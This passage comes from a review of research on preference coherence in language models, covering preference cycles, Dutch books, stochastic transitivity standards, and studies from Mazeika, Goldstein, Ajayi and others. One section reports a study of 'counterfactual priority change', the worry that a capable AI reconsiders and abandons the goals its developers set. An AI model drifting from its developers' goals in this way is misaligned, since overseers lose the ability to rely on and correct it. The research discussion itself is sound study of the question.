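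This reply assumes the model has preferences that are more than a summary of its answers. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that an entity may face no pressure to become coherent if it has no preferences that its choices could frustrate.

### Is a next-word predictor bound to be exploitable?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that greater capability cannot make language models coherent, because of the way they choose their words. His argument about preferences runs as follows:

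1. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, then either outputs the most probable answer or draws one at random.
2. In an ideally rational model, these probabilities fit together according to what the questions mean. The model answers as if it had spread its probability over complete rankings of the options. Its probability of choosing A over B is then the total probability of all the rankings that put A above B.
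3. A good predictor of text remains uncertain, so it spreads its probability over several rankings.
4. This uncertainty leads to answers that form a cycle.

He gives an example with four rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | No | No | Yes |
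| Total probability of "yes" | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A model that always gives its most probable answer will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and a trader can charge for each swap. If the model draws its answers at random, the trader needs only two options. The trader can offer B for A in new conversations until the model accepts, then offer A for B in the same way, charging a small fee for each swap.

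Goldstein constructs a Dutch book along the same lines. Let A and B be events that cannot both happen, and suppose the model divides its probability among three forecasts:

| Forecast | Probability | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
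| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Suppose A and B can't both happen. If the model trades at its most probable answers, it will pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A happens and $40 for a similar bet on B, and it will sell a similar bet on "A or B" for $30. It then loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the forecasts, and the averages for A and B would add up to the average for "A or B".

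The Dutch book and the cycle are both possible, but uncertainty alone does not guarantee a cycle. Suppose the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.4, while B, A, C and B, C, A have 0.3 each. The most probable answers to the pairwise comparisons are B over A, A over C, and B over C, which form the consistent ranking B, A, C. The random utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted spreads probability over every ranking, yet its most probable answers never form a cycle. This is because the option with the higher average utility always has a better than even chance of being preferred. Goldstein says the extent of the problem depends on how much the language model's possible rankings disagree. A larger model could therefore become more consistent if its uncertainty came to resemble noise around a single ranking.

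### Can a language model escape the argument?

Goldstein's results mainly concern questions asked in separate conversations. He accepts that nothing in principle prevents a model from being consistent within one conversation, where its earlier answers are part of the prompt. If the model has already given A a probability of 30 per cent and B 40 per cent, it can work out that "A or B" must be 70 per cent. He describes such a model as an agent that lasts only as long as the conversation. He also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a hostile AI, and that short conversations might therefore be safer.

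Another possible objection is that the model has coherent internal beliefs that its answers fail to express. Researchers have trained classifiers that use a model's internal state to estimate the probability that a sentence is true. Goldstein replies that a state counts as a belief only if it combines with desires to produce action, and that the model's outputs would be incoherent anyway. The second point matters more here because a trader deals with the outputs.

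The model could also make its answers consistent. It might compare A with B and B with C in the usual way, then set its probabilities for A against C to match. Or it might put all its probability on one answer to each question. Goldstein argues that both methods would make the model worse at predicting text, which contains a variety of opinions, and that training penalises extreme predictions.

That reply is much less convincing for a model that has had further training. Goldstein treats such training as irrelevant because the model still chooses its words by probability. But reinforcement learning rewards high-scoring answers whether or not they reflect the variety in human writing, so it can concentrate nearly all the probability on one answer to each choice. If the answers to different choices fit a single ranking, the cycle disappears. But training can also put nearly all the probability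 on each of the three answers that form a cycle.

Reasoning before answering can remove some inconsistencies. A model can write out several forecasts, average them and check that the results are consistent. It will also give the same answer in separate conversations if it does the same calculation in each, as it might when pricing a gamble. But if someone asks whether it prefers visiting Rome or going mountaineering, it may reason differently each time and reach a different answer.

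### What each view predicts

Shah's objection means that researchers must define the options before they test the other views, though it makes no prediction of its own. Omohundro and Yudkowsky's forecast implies that agents will become more consistent across a broad range of choices as they become more capable. A more limited view is that training removes only the inconsistencies that lower a model's score, which fits the doubts of Barrington and of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

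Goldstein's argument is compatible with framing effects shrinking as models become more capable. Framing effects are changes in choice caused by describing the same options in different words. Goldstein assumes that an ideal model treats equivalent questions alike, and he notes that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3 at recognising that "A is B" and "B is A" state the same fact.

As capability rises, the three views predict:

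| Test | Broad forecast | Only scored inconsistencies disappear | Goldstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference cycles | Become rarer, especially where losses are large and easy to find | Become rarer in tasks with scored results but may persist elsewhere | Persist across separate conversations but may disappear within one |
| Framing effects | Shrink, because a trader could exploit them | Shrink where training rewards the same answer to both wordings | May shrink |
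| Gambles | Choices approach expected utility | Choices approach expected utility only where training rewards average results | Choices never fully fit expected utility |
| Stated probabilities | Add up, except where checking costs too much | Add up on the kinds of question that training scores | Fail to add up across separate conversations |

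## Do preference cycles become rarer in more capable models?

Mazeika and colleagues found that preference cycles became rarer as models' MMLU scores rose. For the largest models, three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time. Later researchers also found few cycles in choices between portfolios and gambles, but they found moral judgements less orderly. The researchers' conclusions depend on how they treat the order in which a prompt lists the options, and on what standard they apply to a model whose answers vary.

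### Cycles among 500 outcomes

The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues report 18 open models and 5 closed ones in their main text, but their appendix lists 28 open models, including seven sizes each of Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5. To avoid asking about every pair of outcomes, they began with a random selection. They then added pairs whose outcomes the model seemed to value about equally and had seldom compared with others.

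They fitted a Thurstonian model, the random utility model with bell curves described earlier. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), independently of the other outcomes, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak has mean utility 1, a horse has mean utility 0, and both have variance 1. The fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the formula gives a 76 per cent chance of choosing the kayak. If both variances fall to 0.25, the chance rises to 92 per cent.

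The most probable choices in this utility model never form a cycle, so it will poorly fit a language model whose preferences contain many cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility model predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately for larger language models.

They also looked for cycles directly, by sampling triples of outcomes. The largest models had cycles in less than 1 per cent of triples, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin flips. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, but decisiveness alone cannot explain why they had fewer cycles. A model that always gave the same answer to each pair would still have cycles in about 25 per cent of triples if its answers to different pairs were unrelated. A rate below 1 per cent requires answers that closely fit a ranking.

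It is less clear what the 1 per cent measures. The paper refers to an appendix for details of the sampling, but that appendix covers only robustness checks. One method would be to take the majority answer for each pair and count the cycles. Another would be to calculate the chance that three single answers, one for each pair, form a cycle, as the label on the paper's graph suggests. Suppose a model has one fixed ranking of A, B and C but follows it only 90 per cent of the time. Its majority answers contain no cycle, but three single answers form one 9 per cent of the time. Under the second method, part of the fall could therefore come from larger models following the same ranking more reliably.

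Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence about where the ranking comes from. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict an outcome's utility from the language model's internal state as it read a description of that outcome alone. In larger models, these predictions accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. A model that scores each outcome before comparing it with others would rarely produce cycles. However, a successful probe shows only that the internal state contains this information, and the model may not use it to choose.

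### What averaging over both orders can conceal

All these results average the model's choices for each pair over the two orders in which the prompt can list the options. Mazeika and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o chooses between money and a car. It chooses $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 in either order, but when the amount is $3,000, it picks whichever option is labelled "A". Averaging turns this into a 50–50 split, which they interpret as indifference.

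But a trader chooses the order of the options. Suppose GPT-4o would also pick "A" if the amount were $3,100. A trader could offer it $3,000 for its car, listing the money first, and it would sell. The trader could then offer the car back for $3,100, listing the car first, and it would buy, ending up with the same car and $100 less. Averaging over the two orders would hide this loss, because each choice would appear as a 50–50 split.

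Such a model would not be strictly indifferent either, because an extra $100 should then make it prefer the money. Picking "A" at both amounts looks more like a preferential gap. The published example tests only three amounts, which is too few to show whether there is a gap or how wide it is.

Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models are less likely to pick the same letter regardless of which option it labels, because they have a clear preference more often. These models still do it when the two options are close in value, with GPT-4o tending to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tending to answer "B".

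### Portfolios, identical options and decoys

In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. For example, a model might choose between a 5 per cent return with a standard deviation of 10 per cent and a 12 per cent return with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

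The transitivity test used 1,080 prompts to present each pair in 180 triples in both orders. The researchers combined the two orders in a way that cancels any constant preference for the first or second position. They scored only the triples in which the first two comparisons pointed the same way, such as A over B and B over C. The score is the share of these triples in which the model also chose A over C. Choosing at random would score 0.5.

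Every model did far better than that. Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all scored 1.000, and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.957. Buchanan and Foster report a range of 0.957 to 1.000 in their text, but their table also includes Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 0.857. Even at that score, fewer than one triple in seven formed a cycle, because the triples left out of the scoring cannot contain one.

This is an easier test than ranking 500 unrelated outcomes, because two numbers describe each portfolio completely and a simple formula can rank them all. In a third of the comparisons, one portfolio was better on both return and risk, and the seven open models chose the better one every time.

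The twelve models include two families with more than one size from the same generation. The table shows their transitivity scores under three wordings of the prompt, followed by their scores under the original wording on two other tests:

| Model | Transitivity, original wording | Transitivity, compact wording | Transitivity, neutral wording | Identical options | Added decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
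| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.940 | 0.901 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.963 | 0.983 | 0.269 | 0.763 |

The larger Qwen model is more transitive than the smaller one under all three wordings. The larger Llama model has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, but it is only slightly more transitive under two wordings and is less transitive under the third. The scores are so close to 1 that size can make little difference, and a change of wording can easily have a larger effect.

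On the other two tests, the larger model does worse in both families. In the test of identical options, both letters stand for the same portfolio. Scores range from 0 for a model that always picks the same letter to 1 for a model that gives each letter an equal chance. Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.269, which corresponds to picking one letter about 87 per cent of the time. Buchanan and Foster point out that this costs the model nothing, because it gets the same portfolio either way.

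The order in which options are presented can decide a model's choice when the options are different but about equally good. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open models chose the same position when a pair of portfolios was shown in both orders. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42 per cent of comparisons between portfolios of about equal utility. In these close comparisons, the larger Llama model did this more often than the smaller one (59 against 38 per cent), while the larger Qwen model did it less often (39 against 53 per cent).

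The decoy test adds a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others on both measures. This should not affect the choice between the original two. If the odds of choosing A over B stay the same, the model scores 1. If they triple, for example from 2:1 to 6:1, it scores 0.5. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score, 0.122, and GPT-4o scored 0.301. When two options are close, a decoy could change which one the model picks, so a trader might be able to reverse a trade by adding a decoy, which a test that presents only pairs would not detect.

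These low scores partly reflect decisiveness. The decoy score depends on the gap between the model's internal scores for the two options, and larger gaps can change by more. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but gaps of different sizes, the copy with the largest gaps scored 0.496 and the one with the smallest scored 0.948. So a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model changes its choice more often.

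### What should we require of a model whose answers vary?

A cycle is easy to define for an agent that always answers the same way. For a model that chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time, researchers need a standard for deciding which sets of probabilities count as transitive. Two standards are common in psychology.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. A model that meets this standard has one underlying ranking, and answers that contradict that ranking count as errors.

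The mixture model of transitive preferences allows several rankings. The model draws one at random for each question and answers accordingly, so its answers can vary without any error. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The probabilities of the three statements can therefore add up to at most 2:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

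The same limit applies to the reverse cycle. For up to five options, a set of probabilities fits the mixture model exactly when every triple obeys these limits. With six or more options, the probabilities must also meet further conditions.

A model can meet either standard and fail the other. In Goldstein's earlier example, four rankings gave each of the three statements a probability of 0.6. These add up to 1.8, so the model meets the mixture standard, but its majority answers form a cycle, so it fails the weak standard. A model that always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses C over A half the time, does the opposite. It meets the weak standard because it chooses A over C at least half the time, but it fails the mixture standard because the probabilities add up to 2.5.

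*Do large language models rank moral values?*, a 2026 paper by Wasson, Song and colleagues, adds a stricter version of the weak standard, called the high certainty model. It requires the language model to follow one ranking at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair.

We can compare the standards by asking how well they protect a model from a trader. Suppose the trader offers three swaps in separate conversations and gives up after any refusal. The model loses money only if it accepts all three:

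| Standard the model meets | Highest possible chance that it accepts all three swaps |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 50% |
| Mixture of rankings | 30% |
| High certainty | 10% |

The model that chooses C over A half the time reaches the 50 per cent limit. Goldstein's model fails the weak standard, but it would accept all three swaps only 22 per cent of the time. If models always give their most probable answer, the weak standard rules out the pump except where there are ties, while Goldstein's model accepts every swap. None of these limits applies when the trader repeats refused offers in new conversations, as Goldstein's trader does.

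A model that answers at random meets both the weak and the mixture standards, because all its probabilities are 0.5. Meeting these standards therefore does not show that a model has a ranking.

### Ten Llama models and Tversky's gambles

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) applied the weak and mixture standards to ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were chat or "Instruct" versions, trained further to follow instructions.

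The models chose between gambles from experiments on people. Three of the five sets came from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who designed them in 1969 to produce cycles. In one of them, the gambles range in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Someone comparing neighbouring gambles may ignore the small difference in probability and take the larger prize. The same person may notice the larger difference in probability between the first and last gambles and take the safer one, which completes a cycle.

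Song and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and in six formats, which varied details such as whether the chance appeared as a fraction or a percentage. They ran each prompt ten times, for a total of 60,000 choices. Combining the two orders gave 20 answers per pair in each format.

They then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. One hypothesis was that the choices met a given standard, and the other allowed any choice probabilities. They counted a Bayes factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence against the standard. They calculated 600 Bayes factors, one for each combination of ten models, five sets of gambles, six formats and two standards, and only 11 were below 0.316.

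Ten of the 11 violations were of the mixture standard and one was of the weak standard. All of them occurred in chat or Instruct versions, including seven in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred with the format that showed chances as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made the models less rational. But a base model could also have passed by choosing almost at random. So could a model that always picked the first gamble, because its combined answers would split evenly. Such models pass the mixture standard especially easily. The standard accepts only about 5 per cent of all possible sets of probabilities for five gambles, but even splits lie well inside that region, so they count as strong evidence that a model meets the standard. To tell whether the base models had a ranking, we would need to know how decisive they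 were.

Violations did not fall steadily with size in these results either. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the most, even though it is slightly larger than the smallest Llama 2 chat model.

### Moral values, one order at a time

Wasson and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Llama study, kept the two orders separate. They gave five models pairs of short scenes and asked which was morally worse. In one scene, a boy throws rocks at cows, and in another, a man forbids his wife to wear clothes he hasn't approved. Each scene violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical wellbeing.

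Seven principles form 21 pairs. The researchers wrote prompts for six groups of scenes, from the most to the least severe, and presented each group in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets across the five models. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning turned off. The researchers read each choice probability from the model's scores for the first token of its answer.

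Of the 60 sets, 36 met the weak standard, 13 met the mixture standard and only 8 met the high certainty standard. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the high certainty standard in 6. DeepSeek met the weak standard in 9 sets but never met the high certainty standard, so it often had a ranking but followed it loosely. Gemini did not meet the mixture standard in any set.

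The weak standard's 60 per cent pass rate is not directly comparable with the results for the 500 outcomes, because each set contains 35 triples and fails if even one forms a cycle. If 1 per cent of triples formed cycles, independently of one another, about 30 per cent of sets would fail. The 24 sets that failed must contain at least 24 cycles, or at least 1.1 per cent of the 2,100 triples across all sets. The true rate is probably higher, because one out-of-place answer tends to create several cycles. These models were still far from random, since a model that answered decisively but at random would fit a single ranking in only about one set in 400.

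The order of the scenes had a large effect. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model and severity group, and in 26 of 30 cases, swapping the scenes changed the ranking or the cycles that prevented one. In one severity group, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and second from last in the other.

The researchers then averaged each model's answers over both orders and all six severity groups. After averaging, four of the five models met both the weak and mixture standards, and their rankings were nearly identical. Gemini met the mixture standard, although none of its separate sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any separate set. In the fifth model, Llama 4, about a third of triples formed cycles even after averaging.

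Averaging can make a model look more consistent because inconsistencies in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the probabilities of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" add up to 2.5 in one order and 1.1 in the other. The first set fails the mixture standard, but the average, 1.8, passes. If both sets pass, so does their average, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. Under the weak standard, averaging can remove or create cycles.

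This helps explain why results look worse on the moral test than on the others. Mazeika et al., Buchanan and Foster, and Song et al. all combined the two orders before looking for cycles. But the comparison is not exact, because Wasson et al. also averaged over scenes of different severity, and a model may reasonably rank mild violations differently from severe ones. Wasson et al. do not report the effect of averaging over the two orders alone.

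### An early result that seems to point the other way

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, an earlier paper by Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), appears to contradict the trend. It reports that "preference instability" increases with scale and capability. The paper studies a risk it calls counterfactual priority change. An AI that plans well will reconsider a goal whenever doing so would change what it does next, and it may then abandon the goals its developers gave it.

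To test this, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between cards in the game Dominion, where players compete to build the best deck. They drew 50 random sets of six cards, recorded which card the model preferred in each pair, and counted the cycles. They then showed the model a cycle in its preferences and asked whether it would change them to remove the cycle.

GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo under all six versions of the prompt, which agrees with the later work. It also chose to remove the cycle every time, which GPT-3.5-turbo did not. Lucassen and colleagues count this willingness to change as an increase in instability, because a model that revises its preferences after examining them might also revise the goals that keep it safe.

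Its counts include cycles of every length, so they are not comparable with the rates for triples, and one out-of-place answer can have a large effect on them. Suppose a model ranks six cards perfectly, except that it prefers the worst card to the best. That answer creates 15 cycles, but only 4 of the 20 triples form a cycle.

GPT-4's readiness to remove cycles resembles Omohundro's forecast that a capable agent will look for its own inconsistencies and fix them, except that here the researchers found the cycle and pointed it out. The experiment ended with the model's answer, so it does not show whether GPT-4 would have chosen its cards differently afterwards.

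### How far does the evidence go?

Preference cycles seem to become rarer in more capable models. The best evidence is the fall in cycles among the 500 outcomes, which covers many models and a wide range of subjects. This fall also favours the broad forecast over the view that training removes only the inconsistencies it scores, since few training tasks reward a model for ranking a kayak against a change in interest rates. A low rate is compatible with Goldstein's argument, which implies only that some cycles will persist across separate conversations. The finding applies most clearly to averaged answers from models released by the end of 2024. Wasson and colleagues show that newer models can still produce cycles when each order is counted separately, but they did not compare weaker and stronger versions of the same model.

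It is harder to say whether size is responsible. Buchanan and Foster compared two sizes in each of two families, and the results conflict. Song and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3 but found too few violations to show a trend. Lucassen and colleagues compared two closed models that differ in more than size. Only Mazeika and colleagues tested many sizes within one family, but they plotted cycles against MMLU scores for all their models together. A cycle rate for each of the seven Qwen2.5 models, reported separately for the two orders, would be a much better test of whether size alone makes cycles rarer.

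## Does the measured coherence survive harder tests?

Mazeika and colleagues found few cycles in models' preferences over a fixed list of outcomes, but we can't infer from that what a model will choose when one of the outcomes improves. Suppose a model prefers a backup generator to a course of piano lessons. It should also prefer a better generator to the lessons. If it instead prefers the lessons to the better generator, but still prefers the better generator to the ordinary one, its preferences form a cycle. If the model holds the better generator, a trader could charge it to swap for the lessons, then for the ordinary generator, then for the better generator again.

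In *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar turned this idea into a test. They concluded that even the most capable models they tested are often incoherent, and that coherence does not increase with capability.

### Seven steps from worse to better

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. Only one property should change from step to step, and it has to change in quality, not quantity, so a generator can become more reliable but cannot become five generators. They left out outcomes with no agreed better direction, such as a particular religion gaining followers.

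This produced 146 ladders, which GPT-5.5 then checked in three ways. It compared every pair of steps in a ladder in both orders, and had to agree with the intended order at least 95 per cent of the time. It looked for changes between adjacent steps that affected something besides the intended property. It also sorted all seven steps from a shuffled list, with no mistakes allowed. One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The second check was lenient because the researchers let through 115 ladders on which GPT-5.5's verdict was inconclusive, in addition to the only 9 in which it cleared all six changes.

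Each model in the experiment then compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements about other subjects. It answered each comparison 20 times, ten times in each order, at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer. The win rate is the share of these answers that favour the ladder's outcome. One ladder set against one statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so each model produces 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

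p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing curve | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Failing curve | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The second curve fails because it drops from 0.55 to 0.50, a difference of one answer in 20. The strict monotonicity score is the percentage of a model's curves that pass.

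### Small models, large models and reasoning

The average score was 59.5 per cent across ten models, six of which took the test both with and without reasoning. A fully coherent model would score close to 100 per cent. The table shows the scores of eight of the models:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
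| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | No reasoning mode |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | No reasoning mode |

The scores do not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini beats the larger Standard version with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) may make the small model more coherent.

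Larger models did better on an easier task, choosing between two steps of the same ladder. Without reasoning, Nano picked the better step 95.8 per cent of the time, Mini 98.4 per cent and Standard 99.0 per cent. The larger models are better at recognising an improvement, but not reliably better at giving it the right weight when the alternative is about something else.

Reasoning raised the strict score in five of the six models tested with and without it. The exception was GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, whose score fell by almost nine percentage points. Even Nano with reasoning scored higher than Standard without it. With reasoning on, the GPT-5.4 models could write at most 150 or 200 tokens per answer, while the others could write 3,000. The gains within the GPT-5.4 family therefore come from very short reasoning and don't show what longer reasoning would do.

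### What does a failed curve mean?

A curve can pass without rising, as it does when a model always chooses the comparison statement and all seven win rates are 0. A flat curve can be sensible, since someone who would rather save a stranger's life than own any generator should produce one. But a model that ignored the steps would also pass.

Flat curves account for part of Opus 4.6's high score. Ajayi and colleagues also checked whether each curve rises by more than chance would explain. With reasoning on, 80.1 per cent of Opus's curves passed the strict test but only 58.0 per cent rose significantly, the lowest share of any model. So at least 22 per cent of its curves passed without a significant rise. Opus chose the better step in 98.2 per cent of direct comparisons, so it could distinguish the steps. The flat curves probably arose because it often valued the comparison statement so much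 more, or so much less, than the ladder's outcome that no step could change its choice.

The reverse happened with GPT-5.4 Nano. Without reasoning, 86.1 per cent of its curves rose significantly but only 25.3 per cent passed, so at least 60 per cent of its curves rose overall but failed because they dipped somewhere. Nano's score reflects small reversals more than a failure to respond to improvements.

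Sampling causes some dips, but temperature 0 limits how many. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, repeated comparisons between films ten times at temperature 0 and found that 96 to 100 per cent of a model's answers matched its majority answer. If the ladder models were as repeatable, a change in win rate would usually mean the model had switched its answer in at least one of the two orders. The same repeatability weakens the test for rising curves, which treats 20 answers as independent evidence when many are repeats.

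Two further measures help to separate small dips from serious disorder. Isotonic regression finds the curve closest to the data that has no reversals, and its score is the share of the variation in win rates that this curve accounts for. The failing curve in the table scores 0.998 out of 1, because replacing 0.55 and 0.50 with their average removes the dip. The models averaged 0.932. Seven random numbers drawn from one bell curve would score between 0.27 and 0.53 on average, so the models' fit is good even allowing for how easily a flexible curve fits seven points.

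However, a model that consistently preferred the worse steps would also score well on the isotonic fit, because the researchers fitted both a rising and a falling curve and kept the better one. They use this to explain the results for GLM-4.5 Base, a version of GLM trained only to predict text, which had a strict score of 10.1 per cent but an isotonic score of 0.964. But their own trend test, which detects only upward trends, found one in 87.4 per cent of this model's curves, so small dips in otherwise rising curves seem a better explanation. The researchers read this model's choices from its internal probabilities instead of collecting written answers, which may have made exact ties rarer and tiny dips more common.

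The other measure is a prediction test. For each ladder, the researchers fitted the formula

P(choose the ladder's outcome) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ_c),

where t is the step, γ_c reflects how attractive the comparison statement c is, and σ converts any number into a probability. The constant α sets the starting level, and β measures how much each step changes the choice. They fitted the formula to 80 per cent of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. They then took pairs of answers, one in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, and checked how often the formula gave the first a higher probability. It did so 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.4 per cent when they shuffled the step numbers. The true step numbers gave significantly better predictions in 95.1 per cent of the combinations of ladder and model.

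The finding is therefore more modest than the 59.5 per cent average suggests. Most models respond to the steps, usually in the right direction, but unevenly. So a trader who improves an item by one step cannot be sure a model will value it more highly relative to everything else.

### Are the ladders to blame?

If a model disagreed with the intended order of the steps, a dip in its curve would reflect its own ranking, not an inconsistency. The direct comparisons between steps rule this out for many of the failures. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Standard ordered 85 of the 100 ladders without a mistake, answering 42 questions on each. Yet 41.4 per cent of its curves failed. The other 15 ladders can account for at most 15 percentage points of that, so at least 26 per cent of all its curves failed on ladders it had ordered perfectly.

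Failures were more common on some subjects than others. Without reasoning, the models' average score ranged from 38 per cent on personal freedom to 68 per cent on outcomes for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing disagreements in their training text, which contains more conflicting opinions about freedom and religion than about saving species. That is plausible, but the final set has only three ladders on personal freedom, four on life and species, and one on religion, so one badly written ladder could change these averages a lot.

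The effect of reasoning is also less clear when the other measures are considered. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning improved the isotonic fit but reduced the share of curves that rose significantly. Some of the higher strict scores may therefore come from flatter curves, though the better fit suggests that reasoning also removed real reversals. For GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning hardly changed the isotonic fit and slightly improved the prediction test result, from 94.2 to 95.2 per cent. Its lower strict score is therefore weak evidence that reasoning made it less coherent overall.

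### A stricter rule than having no cycles

A ladder's curve can dip without producing a cycle in the model's majority answers. Suppose a model chooses step 5 over step 4 in 98 per cent of direct comparisons, step 4 over the piano lessons in 95 per cent, and step 5 over the lessons in only 90 per cent. Step 5 is the better generator, so it should not do worse against the lessons. Yet the majority answers still rank step 5 above step 4 and both above the lessons, so there is no cycle. If a trader offered the model the lessons for step 5, then step 4 for the lessons, then step 5 for step 4, each in a separate conversation, the model would accept all three swaps only about 9 per cent of the time.

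What this model violates is strong stochastic transitivity. Write p(A, B) for the probability of choosing A over B. The rule says that if p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 1/2, then

p(A, C) ≥ max(p(A, B), p(B, C)).

Weaker versions of the rule ask less of the third probability. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, the definitions in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) imply:

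| Version of stochastic transitivity | How often the model must choose A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak | At least 50% |
| Moderate | More than 70% |
| Strong | At least 80% |

If a model prefers each step on a ladder to the one below it and satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, its true win rate can never dip on that ladder. Every failure therefore violates strong stochastic transitivity, unless it comes from sampling error or the model disagrees with the order of the steps. Only failures in which the win rate falls below 50 per cent also create a cycle in the majority answers, which a trader can exploit most easily.

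Violating the strong rule is not unusual. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), most models of random choice do not satisfy it, and many experiments have refuted it. The rule can still help distinguish noise from more stable inconsistency.

In a random utility model whose noise has the same distribution for every option, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so the agent must choose A over C at least as reliably as it chooses A over B or B over C. This kind of noise cannot explain violations of that rule that are larger than chance would produce in a limited sample.

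### Can noise around one ranking explain the violations?

In September 2026, Chawla and colleagues applied this test to seven open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model compared 50 items on each of four tasks:

| Task | Question |
|---|---|
| City populations | Which US city has more people? |
| Half-lives | Which radioactive isotope lasts longer? |
| Jokes | Which joke is funnier? |
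| Moral dilemmas | Which person should a self-driving car sacrifice? |

The first two tasks have correct answers, and the last two depend on judgement. The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's responses to such dilemmas.

For every triple of items, the researchers measured how far the model's choices fell short of the strong rule. They ordered the items i, j and k by their average win rate against all the other items and calculated

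shortfall = max(max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0),

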